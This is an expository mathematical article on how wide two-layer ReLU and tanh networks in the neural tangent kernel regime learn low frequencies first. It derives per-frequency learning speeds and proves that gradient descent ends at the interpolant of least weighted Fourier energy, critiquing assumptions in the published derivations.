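# Implicit bias of gradient descent in the neural tangent kernel regime as a weighted Fourier-norm minimisation problem

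## Background: wide networks, gradient descent and frequency

A neural network computes a function that depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training tunes the parameters until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021, *Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting*) put the number of parameters at about 10⁸ for the image classifier VGG19 and 10¹¹ for the language model GPT-3. When parameters outnumber examples, a network can usually fit the examples exactly in infinitely many ways. Trained networks often don't overfit, although in classical statistics models with so much freedom are expected to reproduce the examples and go wrong elsewhere.

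The functions sin x, sin 9x and sin 17x take the same values at the eight points 0, π/4, π/2 and so on up to 7π/4. In signal processing, the frequencies 9 and 17 are called aliases of the frequency 1 at these points. A large enough network can approximate any of the three functions, and all three fit the eight values equally well. Gradient descent, the standard training method, nevertheless ends at one particular function. Researchers call this preference an implicit bias because no term in the training objective encodes it.

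Under assumptions that need some care, gradient descent on a very wide network finds the function with the least energy among those that pass exactly through all the training points (the interpolants). This energy weights high frequencies more heavily than low ones.

### The network and its training

The simplest network for which the result holds has one hidden layer of m neurons. For an input x with d components its output is

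f(x; θ) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + rⱼcⱼ), with rⱼ = |wⱼ| and j running from 1 to m.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is σ(z) = max(0, z). Neuron j has an output weight aⱼ, an input weight vector wⱼ of length rⱼ, and a number cⱼ that sets where it switches on. In one dimension, a neuron's graph is flat on one side of a breakpoint and a sloping line on the other. The breakpoint lies at −cⱼ or cⱼ, depending on the sign of wⱼ, so the whole network is piecewise linear with at most m breakpoints. The parameters, written together as θ, start at random values.

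The training data are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) for some unknown target function f*. The squared loss measures the misfit:

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent repeatedly moves θ a short step in the direction in which L falls fastest. With infinitely small steps it becomes gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), which is easier to analyse. The chain rule then gives the motion of the output at any input x, whether or not x is in the training set:

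∂f(x, t)/∂t = −(1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ, t) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

and the gradients are with respect to θ. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave K its name, usually shortened to NTK. An error at the training point xᵢ changes the output at x in proportion to K(x, xᵢ), so everything that happens between the data points comes through this one function. The equation holds at any width. It is hard to solve in general, because K depends on the parameters and the parameters move.

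### Why the kernel stays fixed

That difficulty disappears at infinite width, as counting powers of m shows. The factor 1/√m in front of the sum carries over to the gradient of every parameter. K is a sum of products of two such gradients, so it is an average over m random neurons, and by the law of large numbers it converges to a fixed function as m grows. During training each parameter moves by an amount of order 1/√m, so each term of the average barely changes. The output still changes by a finite amount, because each of the m neurons shifts it by an amount of order 1/m.

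Jacot and colleagues proved two theorems for networks of any depth. At initialisation the NTK converges to a deterministic kernel, and it stays there over any finite training time. Their proof for the training phase requires an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU, though they remark that this smoothness does not seem strictly necessary. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) removed the limit on training time in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. They showed that if the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel is positive and the learning rate is below a threshold, then with high probability the network stays within order 1/√m of its first-order expansion around the initial parameters throughout training.

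They also tested ReLU directly, training networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for 2¹⁷ steps. The relative change in the kernel shrank roughly as 1/m, faster than the theorem guarantees. The approximation is worse for larger datasets, so how wide a network needs to be depends on the size of the dataset.

Training in which K keeps its initial value is the kernel regime. There the output follows a linear equation with a known solution. Write X for the training inputs, Y for the training outputs and f₀ for the initial output. Provided the kernel matrix K(X, X) is invertible, the network ends at

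f∞(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)).

Networks whose kernel moves during training obey no such formula, and the energy result does not automatically extend to them.

### Removing the initial output

The term f₀ complicates the analysis because it does not vanish as the width m grows. It is a sum of m independent random contributions, each of order 1/√m, so by the central limit theorem it tends to a random function of order 1.

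Nor does training remove it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly what remains. Let F(v) be the function that training would reach from a zero start if the training outputs were v. Linearity gives

f∞ = F(Y) + [f₀ − F(f₀(X))].

The bracketed term is the error left over when the same network fits its own initial output at the training inputs. It is zero at every training point but generally not between them. If the random initial output averages to zero, the trained network's expected squared error is the squared error it would have if its initial output were zero, plus the average square of the bracketed term. For an ordinary network with a hidden layer of 100,000 neurons, trained on 400 examples from a dataset of Boston house prices, the formula for the trained network's output closely predicted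 the actual outputs on the remaining 106 houses.

Shrinking all the initial parameters looks like an obvious cure, but it has side effects. The point θ = 0 is a saddle of the loss, where gradients vanish, and training that starts too close to it is slow and no longer linear. Zhang and colleagues instead train the difference of two copies of the network,

(1/√2) f(x; θ) − (1/√2) f(x; θ′), with θ′ = θ at the start.

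The two copies cancel, so the initial output is exactly zero. Each contributes half of the original kernel, so K is unchanged. This is called the antisymmetrical initialisation (ASI) trick, though "zero-output initialisation" describes it better. An earlier "doubling trick" by Chizat and Bach duplicates only the last hidden layer, with opposite output weights. In a two-layer network this only doubles the kernel, and hence the speed of training, but in deeper networks it removes the earlier layers' contribution to the kernel.

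### Low frequencies first

The Fourier transform rewrites a function as a mixture of waves:

ĥ(ω) = ∫ h(x) e^(−iω·x) dx.

Here ω is the angular frequency, and |ĥ(ω)|² measures the power of h at ω. Some papers use ordinary frequency ξ, in cycles per unit length, with ω = 2πξ. ReLU networks can grow without bound as x grows, so for them we must interpret the integral in the generalised sense of distribution theory.

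Frequency here describes how fast a network's output varies with its input. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, call this response frequency and distinguish it from the more familiar frequency of an image, which describes how fast brightness varies from pixel to pixel. A classifier has high response frequency if slightly altering an image can change the predicted label, even if the image itself is smooth.

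The standard illustration is a network that fits samples of sin x + sin 5x, two waves of equal amplitude. In the run that Zhang and colleagues plot, the output follows the slow wave, sin x, after 2,000 passes through the data. The ripples of sin 5x appear by about 17,000 passes.

Two groups reported this ordering within weeks of each other. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 samples of a sum of ten sine waves, from 5 to 50 cycles over the unit interval. The network learned the slower waves first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, which rules out the explanation that training reduces the largest errors first. Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) named the effect the frequency principle in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, posted on 3 July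 2018. They observed it in networks with one to tens of hidden layers, with several optimisers, and on real images, where they measured frequency along the direction in which the images vary most.

The July paper also contained an early version of the argument about generalisation. A finite sample constrains a function only up to some frequency. A network that starts with little power above that frequency will also end with little there, so it generalises if the target has little power there too. The same researchers noticed that a network with a large random initialisation fitted its training points but fluctuated wildly between them. The bracket in the formula above later accounted for that observation in the kernel regime.

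In 2019, Xu and colleagues found the same low-to-high frequency ordering in VGG16, a deep image classifier, and with a loss other than the squared one. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) traced the effect to the smoothness of the network, which makes its Fourier transform decay at high frequencies. The bias therefore depends on the activation function. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) restates that piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU weaken the bias because they have kinks.

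Networks tend to learn low frequencies first, but whether they do can depend on what one measures. Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?*, compares how fast the error at each frequency changes in absolute terms, and finds that the error at a high frequency can change faster if it starts out large. This is compatible with the sine-wave experiment of Rahaman and colleagues, who divided each component by its target amplitude. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, point out that even in a model with linear training dynamics, a pure wave need not be an eigenfunction of the operator that governs training. Frequencies then mix, and a single wave has no single rate of decay. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, mention a recent hypothesis that the bias toward low frequencies is the core principle behind the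 success of deep learning.

### From an ordering to an energy

Knowing that a network learns low frequencies first does not determine which function it ends up with, because infinitely many speed profiles favour low frequencies and each leads to a different function between the data points. In May 2019, Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *Explicitizing an Implicit Bias of the Frequency Principle in Two-layer Neural Networks*, proposed a specific profile for wide two-layer ReLU networks and proved that training under any fixed profile solves a minimisation problem. They use ordinary frequency and write γ² for the learning speed that we call γ. The argument developed from this paper has three steps, which rest on quite different assumptions.

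**Training gives each frequency its own speed.** Let u = f − f* be the residual, and let u_ρ be the same residual recorded only at the training points, as a row of n spikes with weights u(xᵢ)/n. Then, approximately,

∂û(ω, t)/∂t = −γ(ω) û_ρ(ω, t),

with a learning speed γ(ω) that falls as a power of the frequency. This step assumes infinite width and a particular kind of random start, in which the input weight vectors point in all directions equally and the breakpoints spread over a wide range. In two or more dimensions the derivation also drops a term that comes from the rotation of the weight vectors.

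The right-hand side contains û_ρ, not û, so the frequencies do not simply decay independently. In the eight-point example, û_ρ takes the same value at ω = 1 and ω = 9 because waves at these two frequencies have the same values at the sample points. Training therefore changes the output at both frequencies at once, in the ratio γ(1) to γ(9). If γ fell as 1/ω² and the output started at zero, the transform of the output at ω = 9 would be 1/81 of its value at ω = 1 throughout training.

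**The end point minimises an energy.** Among all functions h with h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training from a zero start selects the one with the smallest

E(h) = ∫ |ĥ(ω)|² / γ(ω) dω.

The literature calls E the FP-energy and its square root the FP-norm, though "weighted Fourier energy" is a plainer name for E. Given the speeds, this step is a theorem that requires only that the dynamics stay linear until the data are fitted. It does not require the squared loss. Zhang and colleagues proved in their paper on initialisation that, in the kernel regime, every loss in a broad class leads to the same end point, although the path differs. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, falls outside that class because its minimum lies at infinite parameter values.

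**The end point is close to the target.** This assumes that the target is low-frequency dominant, with most of its power at frequencies where γ is large. No property of the network guarantees it. The target is itself an interpolant, so the trained network has at most the target's energy, but this bound is useful only if the target's energy is small. Without the assumption, the result can fail, as the eight points show. If their values came from sin 9x instead of sin x, the training data and the trained network would be the same, but the network would be wrong between the points.

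## Proof: how fast a wide two-layer network learns each frequency

The first of the three steps requires an explicit formula for the learning speed γ(ω). In the kernel regime, the NTK K determines all of training. At infinite width, K is an average over random neurons, so we find γ by taking the Fourier transform of that average. In one dimension, this calculation takes only a few lines.

### One dimension by hand

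Write each neuron as aσ(r(x − l)), where l is the breakpoint and r, for this calculation only, may be negative. Let l be equally likely to lie anywhere between −L and L, independently of a and r, with all the training inputs inside that range. The gradients in the three parameters are simple functions of x:

- in a: σ(r(x − l)), a ramp of slope |r|;
- in r: a(x − l)σ′(r(x − l)) = (a/r)σ(r(x − l)), a ramp of slope |a|;
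- in l: −ar σ′(r(x − l)), a step of height |ar|.

Here σ′ is 1 where the neuron is on and 0 where it is off. Differentiating a ramp twice, or a step once, leaves a single spike at l. The spike's transform is e^(−iωl), which has magnitude 1 at every frequency. Each differentiation multiplies a transform by iω, so the ramp's transform falls as 1/ω² and the step's as 1/ω.

K(x, x′) multiplies each gradient at x by the same gradient at x′, adds up the three products and averages over neurons. Hold x′ fixed and transform in x. A ramp of slope s contributes −(s/ω²)e^(−iωl) times its own value at x′. Seen as a function of l, that value is again a ramp, with its kink at l = x′. The average over l is then a second Fourier transform, which supplies another factor −s/ω² and replaces the phase e^(−iωl) by e^(−iωx′). Steps work the same way with 1/ω in place of 1/ω². Adding the three contributions gives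 γ(ω)e^(−iωx′) for the transform of K, where

γ(ω) = (1/2L) [⟨a² + r²⟩/ω⁴ + ⟨a²r²⟩/ω²]

and the angle brackets average over the initial parameters. Putting this into the equation of motion for the output turns the sum over training points into û_ρ, so that ∂û/∂t = −γ(ω)û_ρ, as the previous section stated.

One term comes from changing a or r, which tilts a neuron's ramp and so adds a function with a kink but no jump, with little power at high frequencies. The other comes from moving the breakpoint, which adds a step, with more power at high frequencies. The terms are equal where ω² = ⟨a² + r²⟩/⟨a²r²⟩, and above that frequency most of the learning comes from moving breakpoints. In one of the runs that Zhang and colleagues reported in May 2019, a was uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] and r on [−0.25, 0.25], so the crossover is at ω ≈ 19. In another, both were uniform on [−2, 2], and the crossover is at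 about 1.2. The initial scale of the weights therefore determines which power law matters for a given dataset.

In both cases γ falls as ω grows. *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies* (2023) independently finds that two-layer networks with evenly or uniformly spread biases act as low-pass filters, and that gradient training reduces their high-frequency errors slowly. By contrast, the review *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) notes that the usual iterative methods of numerical linear algebra reduce high-frequency errors faster than low-frequency ones.

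### The exact kernel

For this network one can also do the average over l directly, without transforms. If r is equally likely to be positive or negative, and x and x′ both lie between −L and L, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = ⟨a² + r²⟩ [L²/6 + xx′/2 + |x − x′|³/(24L)] + ⟨a²r²⟩ [1/2 − |x − x′|/(4L)].

The terms in |x − x′|³ and |x − x′| have the transforms 1/ω⁴ and 1/ω² found above. The rest is a constant plus a multiple of xx′. For fixed x′ this is a straight line in x, whose generalised Fourier transform is zero except at ω = 0. So K depends only on x − x′, apart from a component at zero frequency.

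The zero-frequency part is by far the largest part of the kernel, although derivations in the literature discard it as trivial and it has no effect on γ at any other frequency. For L = 10, ⟨a²⟩ = ⟨r²⟩ = 1 and inputs between −1 and 1, the constant term is about 34, while the two terms in |x − x′| never exceed 0.07 and 0.05 in size. Such a network corrects its overall level almost at once but takes hundreds of times longer to learn any curvature. Spreading the breakpoints more widely increases this difference, because more of them lie outside the data and can only contribute straight lines there. The factor 1/2L in γ represents this effect.

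### Any number of dimensions

Luo, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *On the Exact Computation of Linear Frequency Principle Dynamics and Its Generalization*, treat neurons of the more usual form aσ(w·x + b) with d inputs. They assume that a, w and b are independent at the start, that the distribution of w depends only on its length r, and that b has mean zero and a large standard deviation σ_b. Leaving aside one term, to which this section returns, their result in angular frequency is

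γ(ω) ∝ (1/σ_b) (E[r³]/‖ω‖^(d+3) + E[a²r]/‖ω‖^(d+1)).

The constant of proportionality only sets the unit of time. The full proof is in a preprint of the same name by Luo, Ma and colleagues (2020), who work with distributions throughout. The argument below follows the same steps but uses ordinary integrals. Let z = w·x + b, and let g(z) be either σ(z), the gradient with respect to a, or aσ′(z), the gradient with respect to b.

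The first step is the transform of a single neuron. The one-dimensional inversion formula gives

g(w·x + b) = (1/2π) ∫ ĝ(η) e^(iηb) e^(iηw·x) dη.

A neuron is constant in every direction perpendicular to w, so it is a mixture of plane waves whose frequency vectors ηw all lie on one line through the origin. The bias b appears only in the phase factor e^(iηb).

Next, we average over the bias b. The product of g at x and g at x′ is a double integral over η and η′ in which b appears only as e^(ib(η−η′)). If b is normally distributed, this factor averages to exp(−σ_b²(η − η′)²/2). For other distributions, it averages to the Fourier transform of the density of b, which is also narrow when b spreads widely.

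Laplace's method then removes one of the integrals. The Gaussian factor is a peak of width 1/σ_b around η′ = η. If everything else in the integrand varies slowly over that width, one can set η′ = η and keep only the peak's area, √(2π)/σ_b. The next correction is smaller by a factor of order 1/σ_b², so the error is of order σ_b^(−3) against a leading term of order 1/σ_b. What remains is proportional to

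(1/σ_b) ∫ |ĝ(η)|² e^(iηw·(x−x′)) dη.

The inputs now appear only as x − x′ because the bias b is widely spread. Before averaging over b, the integrand contained e^(i(ηw·x − η′w·x′)), which changes when x and x′ shift together unless η = η′. When η ≠ η′, the relative phase varies with b, so averaging over a wide spread cancels these terms. With a narrow spread they remain, and the kernel depends on the positions of x and x′ as well as on their difference.

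The last step is the average over w, in polar coordinates. Put ω = ηw, so that |η| = ‖ω‖/r. Because w points in all directions equally, the lines of waves from all the neurons together cover frequency space evenly in direction. A shell of radius ‖ω‖ has an area proportional to ‖ω‖^(d−1), so the lines thin out by that factor as the frequency grows. The change of variable from η to ‖ω‖ supplies a further 1/r. Together,

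γ(ω) ∝ (1/σ_b) ‖ω‖^(−(d−1)) E[(1/r) |ĝ(‖ω‖/r)|²], summed over the two choices of g.

The pairs (w, η) and (−w, −η) give the same ω and r, but the published constant includes only one of them, so it should be twice as large. This correction changes only the time scale.

For ReLU, |ĝ(η)|² is 1/η⁴ for the gradient with respect to a and a²/η² for the gradient with respect to b. Substituting η = ‖ω‖/r gives the two terms of the result. In the powers of ‖ω‖, the exponents 4 and 2 come from the kink in the activation function, and the additional d − 1 comes from the lines thinning out as ‖ω‖ grows. With ten inputs, doubling the frequency divides the learning speed by between 2¹¹ and 2¹³. The thinning accounts for a factor of 2⁹, which would be the same for any activation function.

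### Why the coefficients differ between papers

In one dimension, the formula of Luo and colleagues has E[r³] and E[a²r] where the hand calculation has ⟨a² + r²⟩ and ⟨a²r²⟩. Both are correct, but they apply to networks with different bias distributions. Zhang and colleagues, in the 2021 paper whose notation the previous section uses, write the bias as r times c. This puts the breakpoint at c or −c, whatever r is, as in the hand calculation. If b is instead independent of w, the breakpoint is at −b/w, so neurons with larger r tend to have breakpoints closer to the origin. The density of breakpoints near the data is then proportional to r, and this extra factor turns the r² from the ramps into r³.

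The bias also moves differently under training. A small change ε in c shifts the breakpoint by ε, while the same change in b shifts it by only ε/r. The step for b therefore has height |a| instead of |ar|, and with the density factor this gives a²r. The a² in ⟨a² + r²⟩ has no counterpart in the other formula because it comes from the movement of the input weight, which Luo and colleagues leave out. Gradient descent depends on the parametrisation, so two networks that can compute the same functions can learn at different speeds and end at different interpolants, even if they start from the same function.

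The remaining discrepancies come from differences in convention. With ordinary frequency ξ, 1/ω² becomes 4π²ξ²/ω⁴, so a factor of 4π² multiplies the second term relative to the first. The formula Zhang and colleagues gave in 2019 includes this factor, while their 2021 version, which uses angular frequency, omits it. Some papers also sum the loss over the training points instead of averaging it, which multiplies all speeds by n.

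### A smooth activation function

The general formula applies to other activation functions once their transforms are known. For tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, |ĝ(η)|² is π² csch²(πη/2) for the gradient in a and a²η² times as much for the gradient in b, where csch is one over the hyperbolic sine. In angular frequency, the result of Luo and colleagues becomes

γ(ω) ∝ (1/σ_b) ‖ω‖^(−(d−1)) E[(1/r)(1 + a²‖ω‖²/r²) csch²(π‖ω‖/2r)].

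For large z, csch²(z) is close to 4e^(−2z), so the contribution of a neuron with input weight size r to the learning speed falls as e^(−π‖ω‖/r), much faster than a power law. In one dimension, with a = r = 1 for every neuron, a ReLU network learns ω = 10 about 4 times more slowly than ω = 5, while a tanh network learns it about 1.7 million times more slowly.

Taking the expectation over r slows this decay. At high frequencies, the few neurons with unusually large input weights do nearly all the learning, because their exponent is smallest in magnitude. If the input weights are normally distributed with standard deviation s, maximising the integrand over r shows that the exponential part of γ falls as exp(−1.5(π‖ω‖/s)^(2/3)), which is slower than exponential decay but faster than any power law. For a ReLU network, the distribution of r changes the two coefficients in the learning speed but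 not the powers of ‖ω‖.

### Testing the assumptions

The least natural assumption is σ_b ≫ 1. As it stands it cannot be quite the right condition, because it does not mention the size of the inputs, and rescaling the inputs changes what counts as a wide spread. The breakpoints show what is needed. For a one-dimensional neuron with input weight size r and a normally distributed bias, the density of breakpoints at x is proportional to

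r exp(−r²x²/(2σ_b²)).

Apart from its zero-frequency part, the kernel depends only on x − x′ to the extent that this density is constant across the data. So σ_b must be large compared with r|x| for a typical neuron and the outermost input. If r|x|/σ_b is 1/3 at the edge of the data, the density there is about 5% lower than at the centre, and the network learns fine detail there about 5% more slowly. If the ratio is 2, the density is 86% lower, and a single γ for the whole input range no longer makes sense.

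With a uniform distribution, the bias need not be large. In one simulation by Luo and colleagues, w and b are both uniform on [−3, 3], so the density of breakpoints is exactly constant for |x| ≤ 1. The training inputs were well inside that interval, which explains why, as they remark, the prediction held although the biases were not very large.

Common practice can be far from this assumption. For example, many people start all biases at zero, which puts every breakpoint of a one-dimensional network at the origin. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) notes that the covariance of an untrained, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer depends only on the activation function and the distributions of weights and biases. These also determine the NTK, so learning speed depends on the bias distribution just as it does on the choice of ReLU or tanh. The kernel that the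 textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives for untrained networks, for example, does not depend on x − x′ alone. A later section covers such kernels.

The other two assumptions are milder. The proof uses symmetry in direction only in the polar-coordinates step. Without it, γ depends on the direction of ω as well as its length, and the learning speed along a direction in frequency space is proportional to the share of neurons whose input weights point along that direction, suitably weighted by r and a. In a two-dimensional simulation, Luo and colleagues drew each component of w uniformly from an interval, which breaks the symmetry by somewhat favouring the diagonals, but the prediction was still accurate.

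The proof uses less independence than the theorem assumes. The variables a and r can be correlated, because they appear together inside one expectation. However, b must be independent of w, and the comparison with the bias rc showed how the answer changes when it is not.

### The term that comes from the input weights

The derivation for general d used the gradients in a and b and ignored the gradient in w. The full kernel of the network with bias b is, with z = w·x + b and z′ = w·x′ + b,

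K(x, x′) = E[σ(z)σ(z′) + a²σ′(z)σ′(z′) + a²σ′(z)σ′(z′) x·x′].

The gradient of aσ(w·x + b) in w is aσ′(z)x, with a factor x from the chain rule, and the product of two such gradients contains x·x′. This factor does not depend on x − x′ alone, however widely the biases spread. Under the Fourier transform, multiplication by x becomes differentiation in ω. If γ₂ is the part of γ that falls as 1/‖ω‖^(d+1), the full equation is

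∂û/∂t = −γ û_ρ + ∇·(γ₂ ∇û_ρ).

The last term makes the learning at ω depend on how û_ρ varies between neighbouring frequencies, so each frequency no longer has a single learning speed. The published version of this term, written in ordinary frequency, is missing a factor of 1/(4π²) that appears in the first lines of its proof.

Luo and colleagues drop the term because the reduced equation accurately predicts the outputs of wide networks in their experiments, and because the term is too complicated to analyse for now. These reasons don't imply that the term is small. In the kernel it is exactly x·x′ times the term before it, so it does not shrink as the width m or the bias spread σ_b grows. It is negligible only if the input vectors have norms much smaller than 1, or if the output weights are so small that both terms containing a² hardly matter.

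We can see its effect in one dimension by writing x = (x − l) + l, where l is the breakpoint. Changing w while b stays fixed adds a ramp of slope |a| and, because the breakpoint also moves, a step of height |al|. Changing b adds a step of height |a|, so the squared step heights sum to a²(1 + l²). Where the steps dominate, the network therefore learns fine detail near x faster than the reduced equation predicts, by a factor of 1 + x². This factor is 1.25 at x = 0.5 and 10 at x = 3.

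The experiments cited in support of the omission barely test it, because the missing term should be small in all of them. In the one-dimensional run where steps dominate, the inputs lie between 0 and roughly 0.5. In the other one-dimensional run, the output weights are at most 0.01 in size. In the two-dimensional run, they are at most 0.2, with input weight components of up to 0.8. These results don't justify leaving the term out for inputs several units long and output weights of ordinary size.

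One-dimensional networks written in the breakpoint form have no leftover term. The derivative with respect to r, with l fixed, is σ′ times x − l. Since x − l vanishes at the breakpoint, the result is a pure ramp, which the hand calculation already includes. The xx′ term in the exact kernel above is separate and affects only straight lines.

With two or more inputs, w can also rotate. Zhang and colleagues split the gradient with respect to w into a part parallel to w, which is again a ramp, and a part perpendicular to w, which is a step multiplied by the component of x perpendicular to w. They drop the perpendicular part, saying it is not easy to check numerically. In 2021 they described the effect of this part in practice as mild and left the details to future study. The learning-speed result is therefore complete for one-dimensional networks in breakpoint form with evenly spread breakpoints,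 but in higher dimensions it is an approximation with no proved bound on its error.

### Frequencies coupled through the data

Even where γ is exact, the sampled residual û_ρ couples the frequencies. Written out, it is

û_ρ(ω) = (1/n) Σᵢ u(xᵢ) e^(−iω·xᵢ),

and each u(xᵢ) is a sum over all frequencies of u. All the dependence on the data sits in û_ρ, which is why Luo and colleagues need no assumption about the size or distribution of the training set. Of the parallel analyses they cite, two assume many points spread uniformly over a sphere, and a third allows uneven data but only on a two-dimensional sphere. Only if the data are so dense and even that û_ρ is proportional to û does each frequency decay on its own, at a rate proportional to γ(ω).

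For evenly spaced points, we can solve the equation completely. As an example, we sample functions of period 2π at the eight points of the previous section, with γ(k) proportional to 1/k² for whole-number frequencies k. The aliases of 1 differ from it by multiples of 8 (9, 17, −7, −15 and so on), and û_ρ is the same at 1 and all its aliases. Adding the equations for these frequencies shows that their shared misfit at the data points decays as e^(−Γt), where Γ is the sum of γ over 1 and all its aliases, or 1.053 γ(1). If the output starts at zero, its component at each of these frequencies k grows to a fraction γ(k)/Γ of the data's amplitude, which is 95% for k = 1, 1.9% for k = −7 and 1.2% for k = 9.

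If the target is instead sin 9x, the output evolves exactly as before, because the training data are the same. The error at frequency 9 falls by about 1% and then stops, although γ(9) is positive and training continues until the fit to the data is perfect. The error at frequency 1 starts at zero and rises to 95% of the target's amplitude. The learning speed γ(ω) is thus the rate at which the output at ω responds to the misfit on the training data, and it is a rate of error reduction only when that misfit comes from ω. The next section shows that the ratios between these speeds also determine the function that training ends at.

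Coupling can have a second source, inside the model itself. Wang and Gu study models with finitely many fixed basis functions, trained on the target over an entire box, so that no sampling is involved. For a learning rate η and the error e_k at frequency k, they split each training step exactly:

new e_k = (1 − ηK_kk) e_k − η Σ K_kl e_l, with the sum over all l ≠ k.

The first part is damping at the same frequency, and the second is mixing from other frequencies. The mixing vanishes for every possible error only if K_kl = 0 whenever k ≠ l. They also factor the damping coefficient K_kk into the share of the wave that the basis functions can represent and the average speed at which training fits that share. A high frequency can therefore lag because the model fits it slowly or can hardly represent it.

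In the infinitely wide network, the same off-diagonal entries appear if the breakpoints are unevenly spread or if one keeps the term from the input weights. Spreading the breakpoints widely and evenly removes the mixing due to uneven spacing. More data weaken the coupling through û_ρ but do not reduce the mixing that comes from the kernel.

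## Proof: training ends at the function of least weighted energy

In the eight-point example, training on samples of sin x ends at 95% of sin x plus small amounts of its aliases. A function's weighted energy is the sum, over its waves, of squared amplitude divided by learning speed, scaled here so that sin x has energy 1. Then sin 9x has energy 81, and the trained function has energy 0.95, slightly less than sin x. Every other function through the eight values has more energy than the trained function. Under the conditions below, for any training set and any learning speed γ, training ends at the function with the least weighted energy among those that fit the data.

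### The theorem

Let h_ini be the network's output before training. Suppose that the output follows ∂û/∂t = −γ(ω)û_ρ, that γ is positive with a finite integral, and that the inputs xᵢ are all different. Then, as t → ∞, the output converges to the unique function h that minimises

∫ |ĥ(ω) − ĥ_ini(ω)|² / γ(ω) dω, subject to h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

If the initial function h_ini is zero, this integral is the weighted Fourier energy E(h). Otherwise, it is the energy of the change from h_ini, E(h − h_ini). The 2019 proof by Zhang and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues repeat, is abstract and covers any linear system that gradient flow fits to data. The version below works directly with waves.

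### The proof

The first step is to see how little freedom training has. The sampled residual û_ρ is a sum of n waves e^(−iω·xᵢ), one for each training point, so the right-hand side of the equation is always a mixture of the n functions γ(ω)e^(−iω·xᵢ). Multiplying a transform by e^(−iω·xᵢ) shifts the function by xᵢ. In ordinary space, therefore, the n functions are shifted copies of a single function,

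G(x) = (2π)^(−d) ∫ γ(ω) e^(iω·x) dω,

and at every moment of training

f(x, t) = h_ini(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ(t) G(x − xᵢ), with dcᵢ/dt = −(1/n)(f(xᵢ, t) − yᵢ).

However many parameters the network has, training adjusts only n numbers, and each cᵢ simply accumulates the error at its own data point.

Next, the output converges to the data. Let A be the n × n matrix with entries G(xᵢ − xⱼ), and let u be the list of errors at the training points. Then du/dt = −(1/n)Au. For any list v of n real numbers,

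vᵀAv = (2π)^(−d) ∫ γ(ω) |Σᵢ vᵢ e^(−iω·xᵢ)|² dω.

This is positive unless the sum of waves is zero at every frequency, which for distinct points happens only if v = 0. All eigenvalues of A are therefore positive, so the errors decay exponentially to zero.

It remains to compare the end point f∞ with other interpolants. Define an inner product that matches the energy, ⟨p, q⟩ = ∫ p̂(ω) q̂(ω)* / γ(ω) dω, where the star denotes the complex conjugate. If q is the copy G(x − xᵢ), the factor γ cancels, and what is left is the inverse Fourier transform of p̂ at xᵢ:

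⟨p, G(· − xᵢ)⟩ = (2π)^d p(xᵢ).

Take any other interpolant h. The difference h − f∞ is zero at every training point, so it is orthogonal to all n copies of G, and hence to f∞ − h_ini, which is a mixture of them. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

E(h − h_ini) = E(f∞ − h_ini) + E(h − f∞).

The last term is positive unless h = f∞, which completes the proof.

The identity is stronger than the theorem because it also gives the exact energy of the error. If training starts from zero, the energy of f* − f∞ is the target's energy minus the trained network's. In the eight-point example, the error's energy is 0.05 if the target is sin x and about 80 if it is sin 9x. Later error bounds depend on this difference.

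### The closed form

At the end of training the coefficients solve n linear equations in n unknowns:

f∞(x) = h_ini(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ G(x − xᵢ), with Ac = Y − h_ini(X).

With a single data point (x₁, y₁) and an initial output of zero, the matrix equation is G(0)c₁ = y₁, so f∞(x) = y₁G(x − x₁)/G(0). The trained network's output is G centred on x₁ and scaled to equal y₁ there. For example, γ(ω) = 2/(1 + ω²) in one dimension gives G(x) = e^(−|x|), so the output decays exponentially on both sides of x₁.

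If we add a second point at distance 1 and both outputs are 1, the equations become c₁ + e⁻¹c₂ = 1 and e⁻¹c₁ + c₂ = 1, so both coefficients are about 0.73. They are smaller than 1 because each copy of G also raises the output at the other point.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues instead computed the minimiser by solving for its Fourier coefficients on a grid of 3,999 frequencies in one dimension and 57,121 in two. They minimised the squared misfit plus 10⁻⁶ times the energy. The number of frequencies grows exponentially with the input dimension, so they did not go beyond two dimensions. The matrix equation has n unknowns in any dimension, but it requires a formula for G.

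### Constants and straight lines

ReLU networks do not quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because their γ is infinite at ω = 0 and its integral diverges there. Luo and colleagues' version for continuous frequencies has the same gap, because it assumes that multiplying any square-integrable function by √γ gives another square-integrable function, which is false for a γ with this singularity.

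The repair is standard in the theory of splines. Where γ is infinite the energy charges nothing, so constants are free. For the ReLU γ, straight lines are free as well. The solution then has the form

f∞(x) = h_ini(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ G(x − xᵢ) + p·x + q, with Σᵢ cᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ = 0.

The two side conditions make the sum Σᵢ cᵢe^(−iω·xᵢ) shrink as ‖ω‖² near zero frequency, just fast enough to keep the energy finite.

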